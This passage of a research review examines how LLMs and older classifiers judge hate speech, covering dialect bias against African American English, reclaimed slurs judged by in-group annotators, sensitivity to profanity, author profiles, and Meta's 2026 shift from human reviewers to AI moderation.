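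This evidence counts heavily against using personas to represent publics, but the verdicts may still have a stable basis. On ordinary hate speech, most of Llama 70B's verdicts didn't depend on its assigned politics. Its verdicts under authoritarian-right and libertarian-left personas had a kappa of 0.80, compared with about 0.5 between two people in Piot and colleagues' English datasets. Agreement was much lower on political abuse, where the average kappa between personas from different corners of the political compass was 0.41.

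Giving the same verdict under every persona does not in itself make a safety-trained model a better judge, because its verdicts may consistently reflect the views of White graduates.

The persona experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not do better. Occhipinti and colleagues found the asymmetry in larger models too, and in Civelli and colleagues' tests the larger models were more partisan. For now, a persona works mostly as an undocumented change to the moderation rules. A platform that wants to flag more posts can instead write a stricter rule into the policy prompt, where users can read it and object. Researchers who want to know what Black or Muslim readers find hateful still need to ask those readers.

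## Whether it matters who is speaking: simulated posts and dialect

A model's judgment of a post can depend on the author's identity, as indicated by a name or photograph, or on how the author writes. Research on the effect of how authors write began with African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people use.

### Two studies from 2019

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compared pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of African American English (AAE) understand the second sentence as harmless.

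They then trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets. The table shows how often each classifier applied a label to tweets that didn't have it. "White-aligned" tweets use vocabulary typical of mostly white areas.

| Training data | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 dataset | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
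| 2018 dataset | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 dataset | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The large gaps are in the "offensive" and "abusive" labels. Errors on the hate speech label were rare, and with the 2017 dataset they fell more often on white-aligned tweets. People who cite this study as proof that hate speech detectors flag Black users tend to leave that out. The distinction between labels matters less on a platform that removes offensive posts along with hateful ones.

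The sociologist Thomas Davidson, who had helped create the 2017 dataset, found a similar problem in it. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE ("black-aligned") and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifier applied a negative label significantly more often to the black-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labeled 4.9% of the black-aligned tweets and 1.9% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

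Nobody had labelled these tweets by hand, so the gap could partly reflect real differences in what people wrote. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with the n-word spelled with a final "-a", the form that Black Americans often use casually, the gap reversed, with 57.8% of black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned ones labelled as hate speech. But among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the 2018 dataset labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech and only 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Differences in the use of a few strong words therefore explain some of the bias, but probably not all of it.

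### How the labels taught the bias

The classifiers had no information about anyone's race. They learned the bias from labelled examples, roughly as follows:

1. Researchers searched Twitter for words on a list of possible hate terms, because a random sample would contain very little hate. AAE speakers used some of these words often, so the 2017 dataset contained a disproportionate amount of AAE.
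2. Crowd workers labelled the tweets without being told who had written them. They marked 77% of the 2017 tweets as offensive, including many that used the "-a" form of the n-word. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled AAE, the more likely it was to have this label (a correlation of 0.42).
3. The classifier learned which words predicted each label. The simple kind that Davidson and colleagues used gives every word or short phrase a weight and adds up the weights. A harmless dialect word that appears mostly in tweets labelled offensive gets a weight towards "offensive".
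4. When the classifier reads a new tweet, several such words can push it over the threshold even if none of them is insulting.

Sap and colleagues tested the second step by changing what annotators knew. They had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets, with a different group for each version of the instructions. Workers who were given no information about the author judged that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race.

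The tweets were the same, so the labels depended partly on what the workers believed about the author. The lower figure isn't necessarily the right one. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

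LLMs learn mainly from general text, so they don't necessarily inherit the bias this way. But if a test treats the old labels as correct, an LLM that shares the crowd workers' bias will score higher.

### Davidson's simulated posts

Six years later, Davidson (2025) tested whether newer models could take into account who wrote a post. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, showed models images of invented social media posts and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. Multimodal models can process images as well as text, so they could see the author's name and profile picture.

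It was a conjoint experiment, in which the researcher varies many features of a post at random and asks people to choose between two posts. A companion paper with the same number of participants, Davidson's *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025), lists the features:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Slur | None, "asshole", "bitch", a homophobic slur, the n-word ending in "-er", its "-a" form, or "cracker" (an insult for white people) |
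| Author | Black woman, Black man, white woman, white man, or anonymous |
| Swearing | With or without "fucking" |
| Topic | Sports, politics, entertainment, work or everyday life |
| Reply from another user | None, agreeing or disagreeing |
| Likes | 0–5 or 25–50 |

With ten texts per topic and ten profiles per type of author, these features give 210,000 different posts. Davidson used first names that earlier research had strongly linked to each race and sex, along with computer-generated faces.

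The participants were American adults, with extra Black and LGBT+ people in the sample. They read a short version of X's hateful conduct policy, which bans attacking people because of race, sex, sexual orientation and similar traits but doesn't mention reclaimed slurs. They then chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate the policy. The models in the companion paper received the same pairs and policy but had to choose the post that moderators should review first.

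Because the features vary independently, each one's effect can be read from simple averages. Posts by Black and white authors contain the same mix of slurs, topics and likes, apart from chance, so a difference in how often they are chosen must come from the author's identity. The design can also show whether the author matters more for some words than for others. Here are invented results for two possible models:

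| Share of posts chosen as the likelier violation | Black author | White author |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, no slur | 25% | 25% |
| Model A, "-a" form of the n-word | 45% | 65% |
| Model B, no slur | 35% | 25% |
| Model B, "-a" form of the n-word | 75% | 65% |

Model A uses the author's race only when it affects what a word is likely to mean. Model B judges posts by Black authors more harshly, whatever they say. Most people would call Model A sensitive to context and Model B racially biased, even though both use the author's race.

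Davidson found that the larger, more advanced models behaved more like Model A, and that their decisions closely matched people's. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, an earlier preprint on GPT-4o, likewise reports that the model recognised norms about who may use a reclaimed slur. GPT-4o made finer distinctions with both visual and textual cues to the author's identity than with only one.

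But the 2025 study also found "pervasive" biases related to authors' demographics and to particular words, especially in smaller models. Its abstract doesn't include the size of these biases or how much remained in the best models. The files listed in Davidson's *multimodal-llms-for-content-moderation-replication* cover GPT-4o, Gemini and a group of open models, all now well behind current models. They also include versions of the posts without a face or without a name, which make it possible to test each cue separately. Some models were especially responsive to the visual cues.

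Prompt instructions could make the models more sensitive to context but could not make them ignore it. A platform that wants to treat every author alike therefore can't rely on telling the model to disregard the profile picture, and would have to remove the picture before giving the model the post.

One reason for caution about applying these results to moderation is that the experiment required a choice of one post from every pair, even if both were harmless, so exactly half of all the posts shown were chosen. It measures which posts seem worse and can't give a false positive rate. A model could judge a white author's use of a reclaimed slur to be worse than a Black author's friendly use, and still flag both when judging them one at a time.

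The second is that every text had to make sense with any of the slurs in it. This kept the comparison fair, but it meant the texts could give little indication of whether a slur was used in a friendly way, so the author's identity probably mattered more than it would in a real conversation.

Agreement with the human benchmark of 1,854 Americans shows that a model follows common American norms, including any unfair ones. If people are generally harsher on Black authors, a model that copies them will still score well.

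The companion paper examined how hard the decisions were for people and for OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose, and all three models produced much longer reasoning. Gemini's written reasoning often classed both posts as breaking the policy before turning to other details, including the author's identity. Davidson suggests that unusually long reasoning could help identify posts for human review. That seems plausible, but his test showed only that the same pairs were hard for models and people, not that the models made the most mistakes when their reasoning was longest.

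### The same sentence from five speakers

Davidson's fictional authors differed in name and face, but their dialect stayed the same. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, varied dialect as well. They took 3,000 sentences from online forums, 600 of them hateful, and asked four models to classify each one. They then indicated that the speaker was African American, British, Indian, Jamaican or Singaporean in one of two ways:

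- They stated it, by putting the sentence after a phrase such as "The Indian person said".
- They implied it, by having Llama 3 8B rewrite the sentence in the dialect.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped from the original. The first number in each cell is for stated identity and the second is for dialect.

| Speaker | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
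| African American | 24.0 / 14.4 | 3.7 / 10.1 | 13.3 / 20.0 | 2.3 / 8.5 |
| British | 12.7 / 12.6 | 3.2 / 12.6 | 10.0 / 20.6 | 1.8 / 10.5 |
| Indian | 22.9 / 14.1 | 3.3 / 12.0 | 12.5 / 20.9 | 2.2 / 10.7 |
| Jamaican | 18.5 / 12.1 | 3.5 / 8.9 | 11.5 / 22.6 | 1.9 / 7.7 |
| Singaporean | 12.4 / 15.3 | 3.0 / 12.0 | 9.5 / 23.0 | 1.8 / 10.5 |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The published version, by Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), reports the same overall pattern, in which dialect changes more verdicts than a stated identity does and larger models are more stable.

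The results for stated identity are easier to interpret. Quoting a sentence could itself change a verdict, but only the label differs between the five groups, so differences in their results must come from the label. "African American" caused the most flips in all four models. The gap between it and "British" was 11 percentage points for the small Llama model, but only half a point for GPT-4 Turbo, or about 15 sentences out of 3,000. On this evidence, the problem with stated identity had nearly disappeared in the best of the four models.

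The dialect results look worse. GPT-4 Turbo classified 99% of the original sentences correctly. If the rewriting preserved their meaning, the 8.5% of verdicts that flipped would have raised the model's error rate from 1% to at least 7.5%.

But the rewriting didn't always preserve the meaning. In one of the preprint's examples, the speaker wants to "shoot these kid like a good American". In the British version, he is "proper gutted" about "young whippersnappers" and recommends a "good ol' fashioned British bashing". Llama 3 8B classified the original as hateful and the British version as not hateful, which is defensible because the British version no longer mentions shooting. The African American version of a harmless remark about a medical procedure added a sentence about having no time for "no mess", and Llama classified it as hateful. Malik and colleagues checked random samples and judged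 that the meaning had survived, but these examples suggest their standard was generous.

There was also no control in which Llama rewrote the sentences in ordinary American English, which would have shown how many verdicts flip simply because a sentence was rewritten. The British figures are the nearest substitute, and three of the four models flipped more verdicts for British English than for African American English. Much of the flipping therefore seems more likely to be a reaction to strange, exaggerated text than prejudice against Black speakers.

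A flip can also go in either direction, and only a flip from harmless to hateful can silence the speaker. The preprint is inconsistent about which direction was more common. In its more detailed analysis, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo mostly kept their harmless verdicts and more often changed hateful ones to harmless. When a harmless verdict changed, the African American and Jamaican versions were the most likely to be called hateful. This pattern fits the 2019 findings better than the overall flip rates do.

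### Few measurements of newer models

The obvious next test would be to have people who know AAE label real posts by its speakers, give the same posts to current LLMs, and count the harmless ones that the models label as hateful. Few 2026 studies have run a test close to this.

Wang and Song measured false positives, but they varied the group a sentence was about, not who wrote it. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026) also found in *Policy Over Purpose* that all the systems they tested did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Reclaimed slurs are only a small part of AAE, so neither result shows how a model treats the dialect's grammar or ordinary vocabulary.

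Other recent work covers neighbouring questions:

- *How AI Fails* (2025), a teaching tool, shows a toxicity model with a higher false positive rate for AAE than for standard American English at nearly every threshold.
- *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that label emotions. The best ones more often saw anger and disgust that weren't there in texts with many AAE features, and GPT-4o mini missed joy in AAE texts at least 3.5 times as often as in others.
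- Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two small models refused more requests when the user claimed to be Black, but almost none when the request was in AAE.

The emotion results are the most worrying of these for hate speech detection, because a model that mistakes cheerful banter for anger will probably also misjudge whether it is hostile. The refusal results suggest that dialect does not always count against the speaker, and that a model's reaction to it depends on the task.

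Newer models may also have trouble with the dialect because they saw little of it in training. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American language in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity had removed it. The bias of older classifiers may therefore have limited what later models could learn. But current models are also much better at reading context, so I expect them to do better on AAE than the 2019 classifiers, though they could do worse.

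### Whether the judge should know

Better measurements wouldn't settle whether a model should consider the speaker at all. Sap and colleagues give the example of a greeting, "Wussup" followed by the "-a" form of the n-word, which Perspective scored 90% for toxicity, compared with 7% for "What's up, bro!". The same words are just a greeting between Black friends but could be a taunt from a white stranger.

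In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues analysed, the "-a" form appeared in about 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. The white-aligned collection is much larger, so these rates amount to roughly 25,000 black-aligned tweets and 22,000 white-aligned ones. A judge that looks only at the word has to treat all of these tweets alike. It can either flag them all, and so flag black-aligned tweets at 15 times the rate of white-aligned ones, or pass them all, including any racist uses among the 22,000.

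The best argument for ignoring the speaker is that the same rule then applies to everyone. A platform can publish the rule, users can predict how it will apply, and nobody has to disclose their race or have a machine guess it. A racist gains nothing by using a photograph of a Black person. Ignoring the speaker also avoids the risk that a model allowed to consider race for one word will consider it where it is irrelevant. Davidson's finding of remaining demographic biases suggests some models do this.

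The best argument for considering the speaker is that it helps the judge apply the rule correctly. X's policy bans attacks on people because of their race, and a greeting between friends isn't an attack. On this view, the Black author's identity is evidence that he did nothing the policy prohibits, not grounds for an exemption. A judge that discards this evidence will make more mistakes, and most of them will harm the people the policy is meant to protect. People already use this evidence when they judge such posts.

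This argument is persuasive when the judge knows who is speaking, but a platform usually has to guess. Dialect is a poor guide to race. In one collection of tweets whose authors had reported their race, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between AAE vocabulary and being African American. Even if a model guessed correctly 90% of the time, on the 47,000 tweets with the "-a" form it would wrongly flag about 2,500 by Black authors and wrongly excuse about 2,200 by white authors, treating the two groups as Black and white authors. It would tend to penalise Black authors who don't look or write as the model expects.

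Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, point out that adjusting the threshold to make a system less sensitive to a whole dialect also reduces the protection its speakers get from abuse written in that dialect.

Many posts are clear enough from their text that a model doesn't need to guess who wrote them. Sabadin and colleagues compare two HateCheck sentences that use forms of the n-word. In one, the speaker tells someone they are "just" an n-word to him. In the other, he says he loves his friends, the "closest thing to family I got for real". A competent model can tell these apart without knowing anything about the author.

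When a sentence is unclear on its own, the relationship between the people is often more useful than their race. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult to a 13-year-old but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise. A long, friendly exchange before the greeting would likewise be good evidence that it isn't a taunt. A platform could show the model the conversation but withhold the name and photograph, then send posts that are still unclear to a person instead of removing them automatically.

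This would avoid most of the guessing but not all of the disagreement. Davidson and colleagues asked in 2019 what a platform should do when a white user applies the word to a Black user, and how far their relationship should matter. Some Black readers would object to the word even from a friend, and the model can't tell from a friendly thread whether this reader is one of them. Withholding the profile also leaves the dialect in place. Removing the dialect would mean rewriting the post, with the same risk of changing its meaning that Malik and colleagues faced.

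## Reclaimed slurs judged by the communities that use them

Crowd workers who know nothing about a post's author often can't tell whether a slur in it is used in a friendly way. People from the group the slur was meant to insult should be better judges, so several research teams have asked them to supply the gold labels. These annotators disagree with one another a great deal, which makes it hard to say how badly the models do.

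### One post, two possible authors

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied slurs reclaimed by transgender and non-binary people. They started with tweets by users who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles and kept those that used a slur without obvious hostility but that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, rated as highly toxic. They replaced each slur with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with eight terms, from "queer", which many people now use neutrally, to slurs that remain taboo.

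Two of six transgender and non-binary annotators judged each post. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, under which a pejorative slur counted as harmful only when an outsider used it.

The three LLMs in the study, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now mainly of historical interest. The basic prompt gave them the definition of harm and a post. The fullest prompt also stated whether the author belonged to the group and included four worked examples with explanations. The table shows results for in-group authors. Its figures for harmless posts are estimates from the reported precision and recall.

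| | Harmful posts flagged, basic prompt | Harmless posts flagged, basic prompt | Harmful posts flagged, fullest prompt | Harmless posts flagged, fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 81% | 90% | 37% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 70% | 78% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 38% | 28% | 11% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged about four in five harmless posts as harmful. The fullest prompt cut that share by more than half, and the model missed only a few more harmful posts, so even these old models could make some use of the author's identity. With Mistral, the fullest prompt mostly led the model to flag fewer posts overall.

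Dorn and colleagues emphasise that the models did worst on posts whose wording shows that the author belongs to the group, such as one containing the phrase "some of us". F1 on these posts never exceeded 0.24, mainly because they are hardly ever harmful. The reported recalls imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts were, and with so few, even a modest false positive rate makes precision low. GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with about 80% overall, so it seems to have made some use of the wording, though 60% is still far too high.

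The models' scores also depended heavily on which slur a post contained. With the basic prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each LLM's scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' ratings.

### Three slurs and 21 annotators

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected judgments on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a homophobic slur) and the b-word ("bitch"). (De Kock and colleagues' study of extremist forums has the same acronym but is unrelated.) Six people annotated the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts. All of them belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur they judged. The researchers recruited them through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, so they are hardly typical of their communities.

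The table shows how well they agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha (as with kappa, 0 is what chance would give).

| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, if the author is in-group? | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Should a model report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Should a model report it, if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
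| Average over all seven questions | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

These scores are very low, and some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. In other posts, the f-word meant cigarettes or the b-word meant an actual dog, and annotators weren't sure how to answer. The boundaries of a community are also unclear. One trans interviewee thought that gay men had reclaimed the f-word, and that a trans person using it would therefore be an outsider.

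Dorn and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors. That looks too high, because their annotators agreed on the rating for 83% of posts. With so few posts rated harmful, that level of agreement would ordinarily mean a kappa nearer 0.35, or somewhat more if near misses earned partial credit. Their annotators also had a detailed definition of harm, while Chance and colleagues asked people what they personally would want a model to report.

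Chance and colleagues then compared these answers with scores from Perspective API. For n-word posts, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.14 for outsiders. Perspective scored every post containing the word at 0.40 or higher, in effect treating all authors as outsiders.

### Eight systems on the same posts

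Google is retiring Perspective, and in 2026 Chance and Chang tested possible replacements on the same 300 posts. They audited four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a small chatbot they call WildChat) and four moderation models (OpenAI's, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard). They counted a post as reclaimed if most annotators saw the slur as an expression of pride or camaraderie, and as derogatory if most chose "neither".

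With all three slurs pooled, the systems' kappas with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than a program that always answered "reclaimed", and only when the prompt included definitions. Moderation models as a group were no better or worse than general-purpose ones.

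WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Llama Guard 3 classified almost everything it flagged as hate, whether or not the annotators considered the slur reclaimed. The Annenberg School for Communication reported that two older systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation model, reacted to slurs in a similar way even in invented sentences of praise. OpenAI's moderation model also made the opposite mistake, giving many derogatory uses of the b-word a hate score near zero.

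The models that wrote explanations focused more on how a slur hurts people than on why its targets might use it. When they called an n-word post reclaimed, they referred to "communities" and "empowerment" but rarely mentioned Black people unless the prompt mentioned the in-group. They readily named LGBTQ+ people when explaining the f-word.

### What the definitions changed

Chance and Chang also tested a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. For ShieldGemma, which judges text against a written policy, they instead added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Neither change applied to WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, because their output in this test didn't depend on the prompt.

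The addition raised ShieldGemma's F1 on reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64. This looks like a big improvement, but a program that flagged posts at random could get the same scores:

| Share of posts flagged at random | Precision on reclaimed uses | Recall on reclaimed uses | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0 |
| None | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0 |

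Most of the posts count as reclaimed, so F1 rises as the program flags fewer of them. ShieldGemma's improved score is still below the 0.74 it would have received by flagging nothing.

Adding this statement to the policy lowered ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, however, the two reductions were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the probability fell more for derogatory posts. A platform that added the statement would wrongly remove fewer friendly posts, but it would also miss more abuse.

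The longer prompt also raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Chance and Chang count a prompt as better than random if more than half of the verdicts it changes become correct. That threshold is too low for a prompt that mainly makes a model answer "reclaimed" more often, because 59% of such changes would be correct by luck.

Definitions had a clearer effect on the explanations. Without definitions, models cited features of the post, such as emojis and hashtags, but when the prompt included them, models repeated its wording, including "camaraderie" and "low opinion", whichever verdict they gave. A moderator reading these explanations would learn what the rule says but little about why the model classified a post as breaking it.

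### How much weight the labels can bear

An alpha of about zero means that one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's. The majority label for an n-word post is then close to random, and no model could be expected to predict it.

For comparison, the table gives a rough estimate of the kappa that one more member of the community would have with the majority label. This assumes that the new member would disagree with the existing annotators as much as they disagree with one another, and that people's disagreements are independent.

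| Slur | Alpha on "reclaimed or not" | Expected kappa of another member | Kappas of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | −0.03 | about 0 | Nearly all negative, best 0.04 |
| f-word | 0.10 | about 0.15 | Some positive, some negative |
| b-word | 0.21 | about 0.3 | Highest of the three |

The models did best where people agreed most and worst where people agreed least. With 100 posts per slur, a kappa between about −0.2 and 0.2 could also easily arise by chance. The audit's kappas are therefore weak evidence that the models misjudge posts, or that they misjudge the n-word more than the other slurs. Chance and Chang acknowledge that the task is hard for people too, but they describe the result for the n-word as a burden on Black users.

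The systems were also answering somewhat different questions from the annotators:

- The annotators had to suppose that the author was in-group. The short prompt didn't tell the models this, and Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard never received the instruction at all. In Dorn and colleagues' study, the same change of assumption moved the share of harmful posts from 82.4% to 15.5%.
- "Neither" isn't the same as "derogatory". A post that uses the f-word to mean cigarettes insults nobody, but a moderation model that correctly lets it through gets marked wrong.
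- Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard don't say whether a slur is reclaimed. Chance and Chang treated any flag as a verdict of "derogatory", although a post can use one slur in a friendly way and still attack someone. In 25 of the 300 posts, more than one of the three slurs appeared.
- WildGuard's makers designed it to spot harmful requests to chatbots, not harmful social media posts.

Another problem is that 141 of the 300 posts come from DynaHate, a collection of sentences that people made up to fool a hate speech classifier. These sentences have no real speaker or audience, and no relationship between them, so there may be no good answer to whether a slur is reclaimed.

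Some of the audit's findings don't depend on the disputed labels. A system that flags nearly every post containing these words, as WildGuard did, can't be separating friendly uses from hostile ones, however the posts are labeled. The systems also differed greatly on identical posts, so a user's chance of losing a friendly post depends on which system the platform uses. The ShieldGemma result is a good reason to test any new policy wording on abusive posts as well as friendly ones.

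Wang and Song's test of current models, which had much clearer gold labels, gives some support to the claim that the models do worst on the n-word. Most of GLM's false positives on statements about Black people also involved reclaimed slurs, but this evidence comes from one model and a handful of sentences. The models in the audit are all well behind those of late 2026. Newer models are probably better at using the context in a post, but they still can't recover context that the post leaves out.

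### Swearing as a cue

Ordinary swearing can mislead models too. In March 2026, Ye, Song and colleagues tested this in *Profanity as a cue* by editing HateCheck sentences. They masked a swear word or slur, replaced it with the tag "profanity", or added a general swear word to a sentence that had none. They tested Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and four open LLMs with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

Models often flagged harmless sentences as hateful when they contained swearing. Masking the swear word fixed most of these errors and often brought accuracy close to 100%. Adding a swear word to a harmless sentence greatly reduced accuracy, especially for the larger models. Adding one to a hateful sentence made little difference to the LLMs, which had usually classified the sentence as hateful already.

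Masking also made models miss more of the hateful sentences, but this result is harder to interpret because masking a slur may remove what made the sentence hateful, as Ye and colleagues concede. Adding a swear word can also change what a sentence means. "There are a lot of Muslims on my street" is neutral, but most readers would hear a complaint if "Fuck." followed it. Some apparent errors on edited sentences may therefore be reasonable judgments.

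Asking the models to reason before answering had mixed effects, perhaps partly because they were prompted to check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful.

Llama Guard 3 was the least affected by these edits, even though it flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates in Chance and Chang's audit. A moderation model can evidently learn to ignore ordinary swearing while still flagging slurs, so platforms should test the two separately.

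### What an author's profile adds

If a slur's meaning depends on who uses it, information about the author should help identify reclaimed uses. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition for detecting reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms, tested this on real posts in three languages. For Italian and Spanish, teams could use the author's profile biography as well as the post. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) reports that 19 teams entered. Five annotators judged each of the 4,983 posts, and the organisers tried to balance annotators from inside and outside the LGBTQ+ community.

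| Language | Annotators' alpha | Share of posts reclaimed | Best macro-F1, post only | Best macro-F1, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 19% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 15% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.16 | 9% | 0.64 | Not available |

The systems again did best where the annotators agreed most. Italian was also easier because the word alone was often enough to tell whether its use was reclaimed. In the Italian test set, three altered spellings of a common slur appeared 61 times and were reclaimed every time, while "trans" was reclaimed in only 5 of 456 uses. A system could score well by learning which words tend to be reclaimed, but it would then misjudge a hostile post that used one of those spellings.

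As in Chance and Chang's audit, a "not reclaimed" label doesn't mean a post is hateful, since "trans" is usually just a description. Some labels are also doubtful. One English post that jokes about using a slur for trans people as shorthand for a car's transmission has the gold label "reclaimed".

The English macro-F1 scores overstate how well the systems recognize reclaimed slurs, because half of each score comes from ordinary posts, which are more common and easier to classify. The system in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) had a macro-F1 of 0.62 in English, the average of 0.93 on ordinary posts and 0.31 on reclaimed ones.

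Few teams relied mainly on an LLM. Torres-León, Cardoso-Moreno and colleagues (2026) won the English task with Claude 4.5 Haiku, given a list of reclaimed terms and examples of similar posts, but scored well below the organisers' simple baseline in Italian. Very small LLMs did badly. In Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez's *I2C At MultiPRIDE* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters had an F1 of 0.40 on reclaimed Italian posts, compared with 0.74 for an older type of classifier. No team entered a frontier model, so the competition doesn't show how well one would do.

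Author biographies mostly didn't help. Ferrando and colleagues compared 24 systems with and without them, and 15 did worse with biographies while nine did better. The largest gain in macro-F1 was 0.03, and the largest loss was 0.15. Teams whose scores dropped blamed biographies like "Music lover" or "Madrid", which don't indicate whether the author belongs to the community. Dorn and colleagues' better results are consistent with this explanation, because their fullest prompt stated which group the author belonged to.

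Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 guess from each post and biography whether the author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community, and trained part of their system on the guesses. On their own development data, the system's macro-F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system without the guesses. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

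DeepSeek marked about 40% of the posts' authors as affiliated with the community, but only 15% to 19% of the posts used slurs in a reclaimed way. Even a correct guess would therefore leave many posts undecided, since gay and trans people also quote slurs, discuss them and sometimes use them to insult one another. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and used the guesses only for training. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities at all, because it would support surveillance. A platform that did so would be guessing its users' sexuality and, on the evidence from MultiPRIDE, would gain little or nothing from it.

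## Meta's move from human reviewers to AI in 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is replacing much of its human review of posts with LLMs. This is the largest known use of LLMs for moderation. The company says the models make fewer mistakes than people, but it has supported this with only two percentages and has given little explanation of how it measured them.

### What the LLMs replaced

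Meta has used AI for years to detect spam and abuse, and has also paid people from firms such as Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Oversight Board (2024), a body that Meta set up to review its decisions, wrote that machines already made most moderation decisions. In 2026, LLMs took over a large part of the work that Meta had left to people.

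This happened in stages:

- In January 2025, Meta said it would stop using automated systems to look for every kind of violation, because this had caused "too many mistakes". EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* adds that Meta was using LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rule. A mistake at that stage would leave a bad post up but wouldn't remove a good one.
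- In May 2025, Meta said LLMs were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", as WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported.
- In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems "over the next few years", each one only after it had consistently beaten existing methods. It would also rely less on outside vendors.
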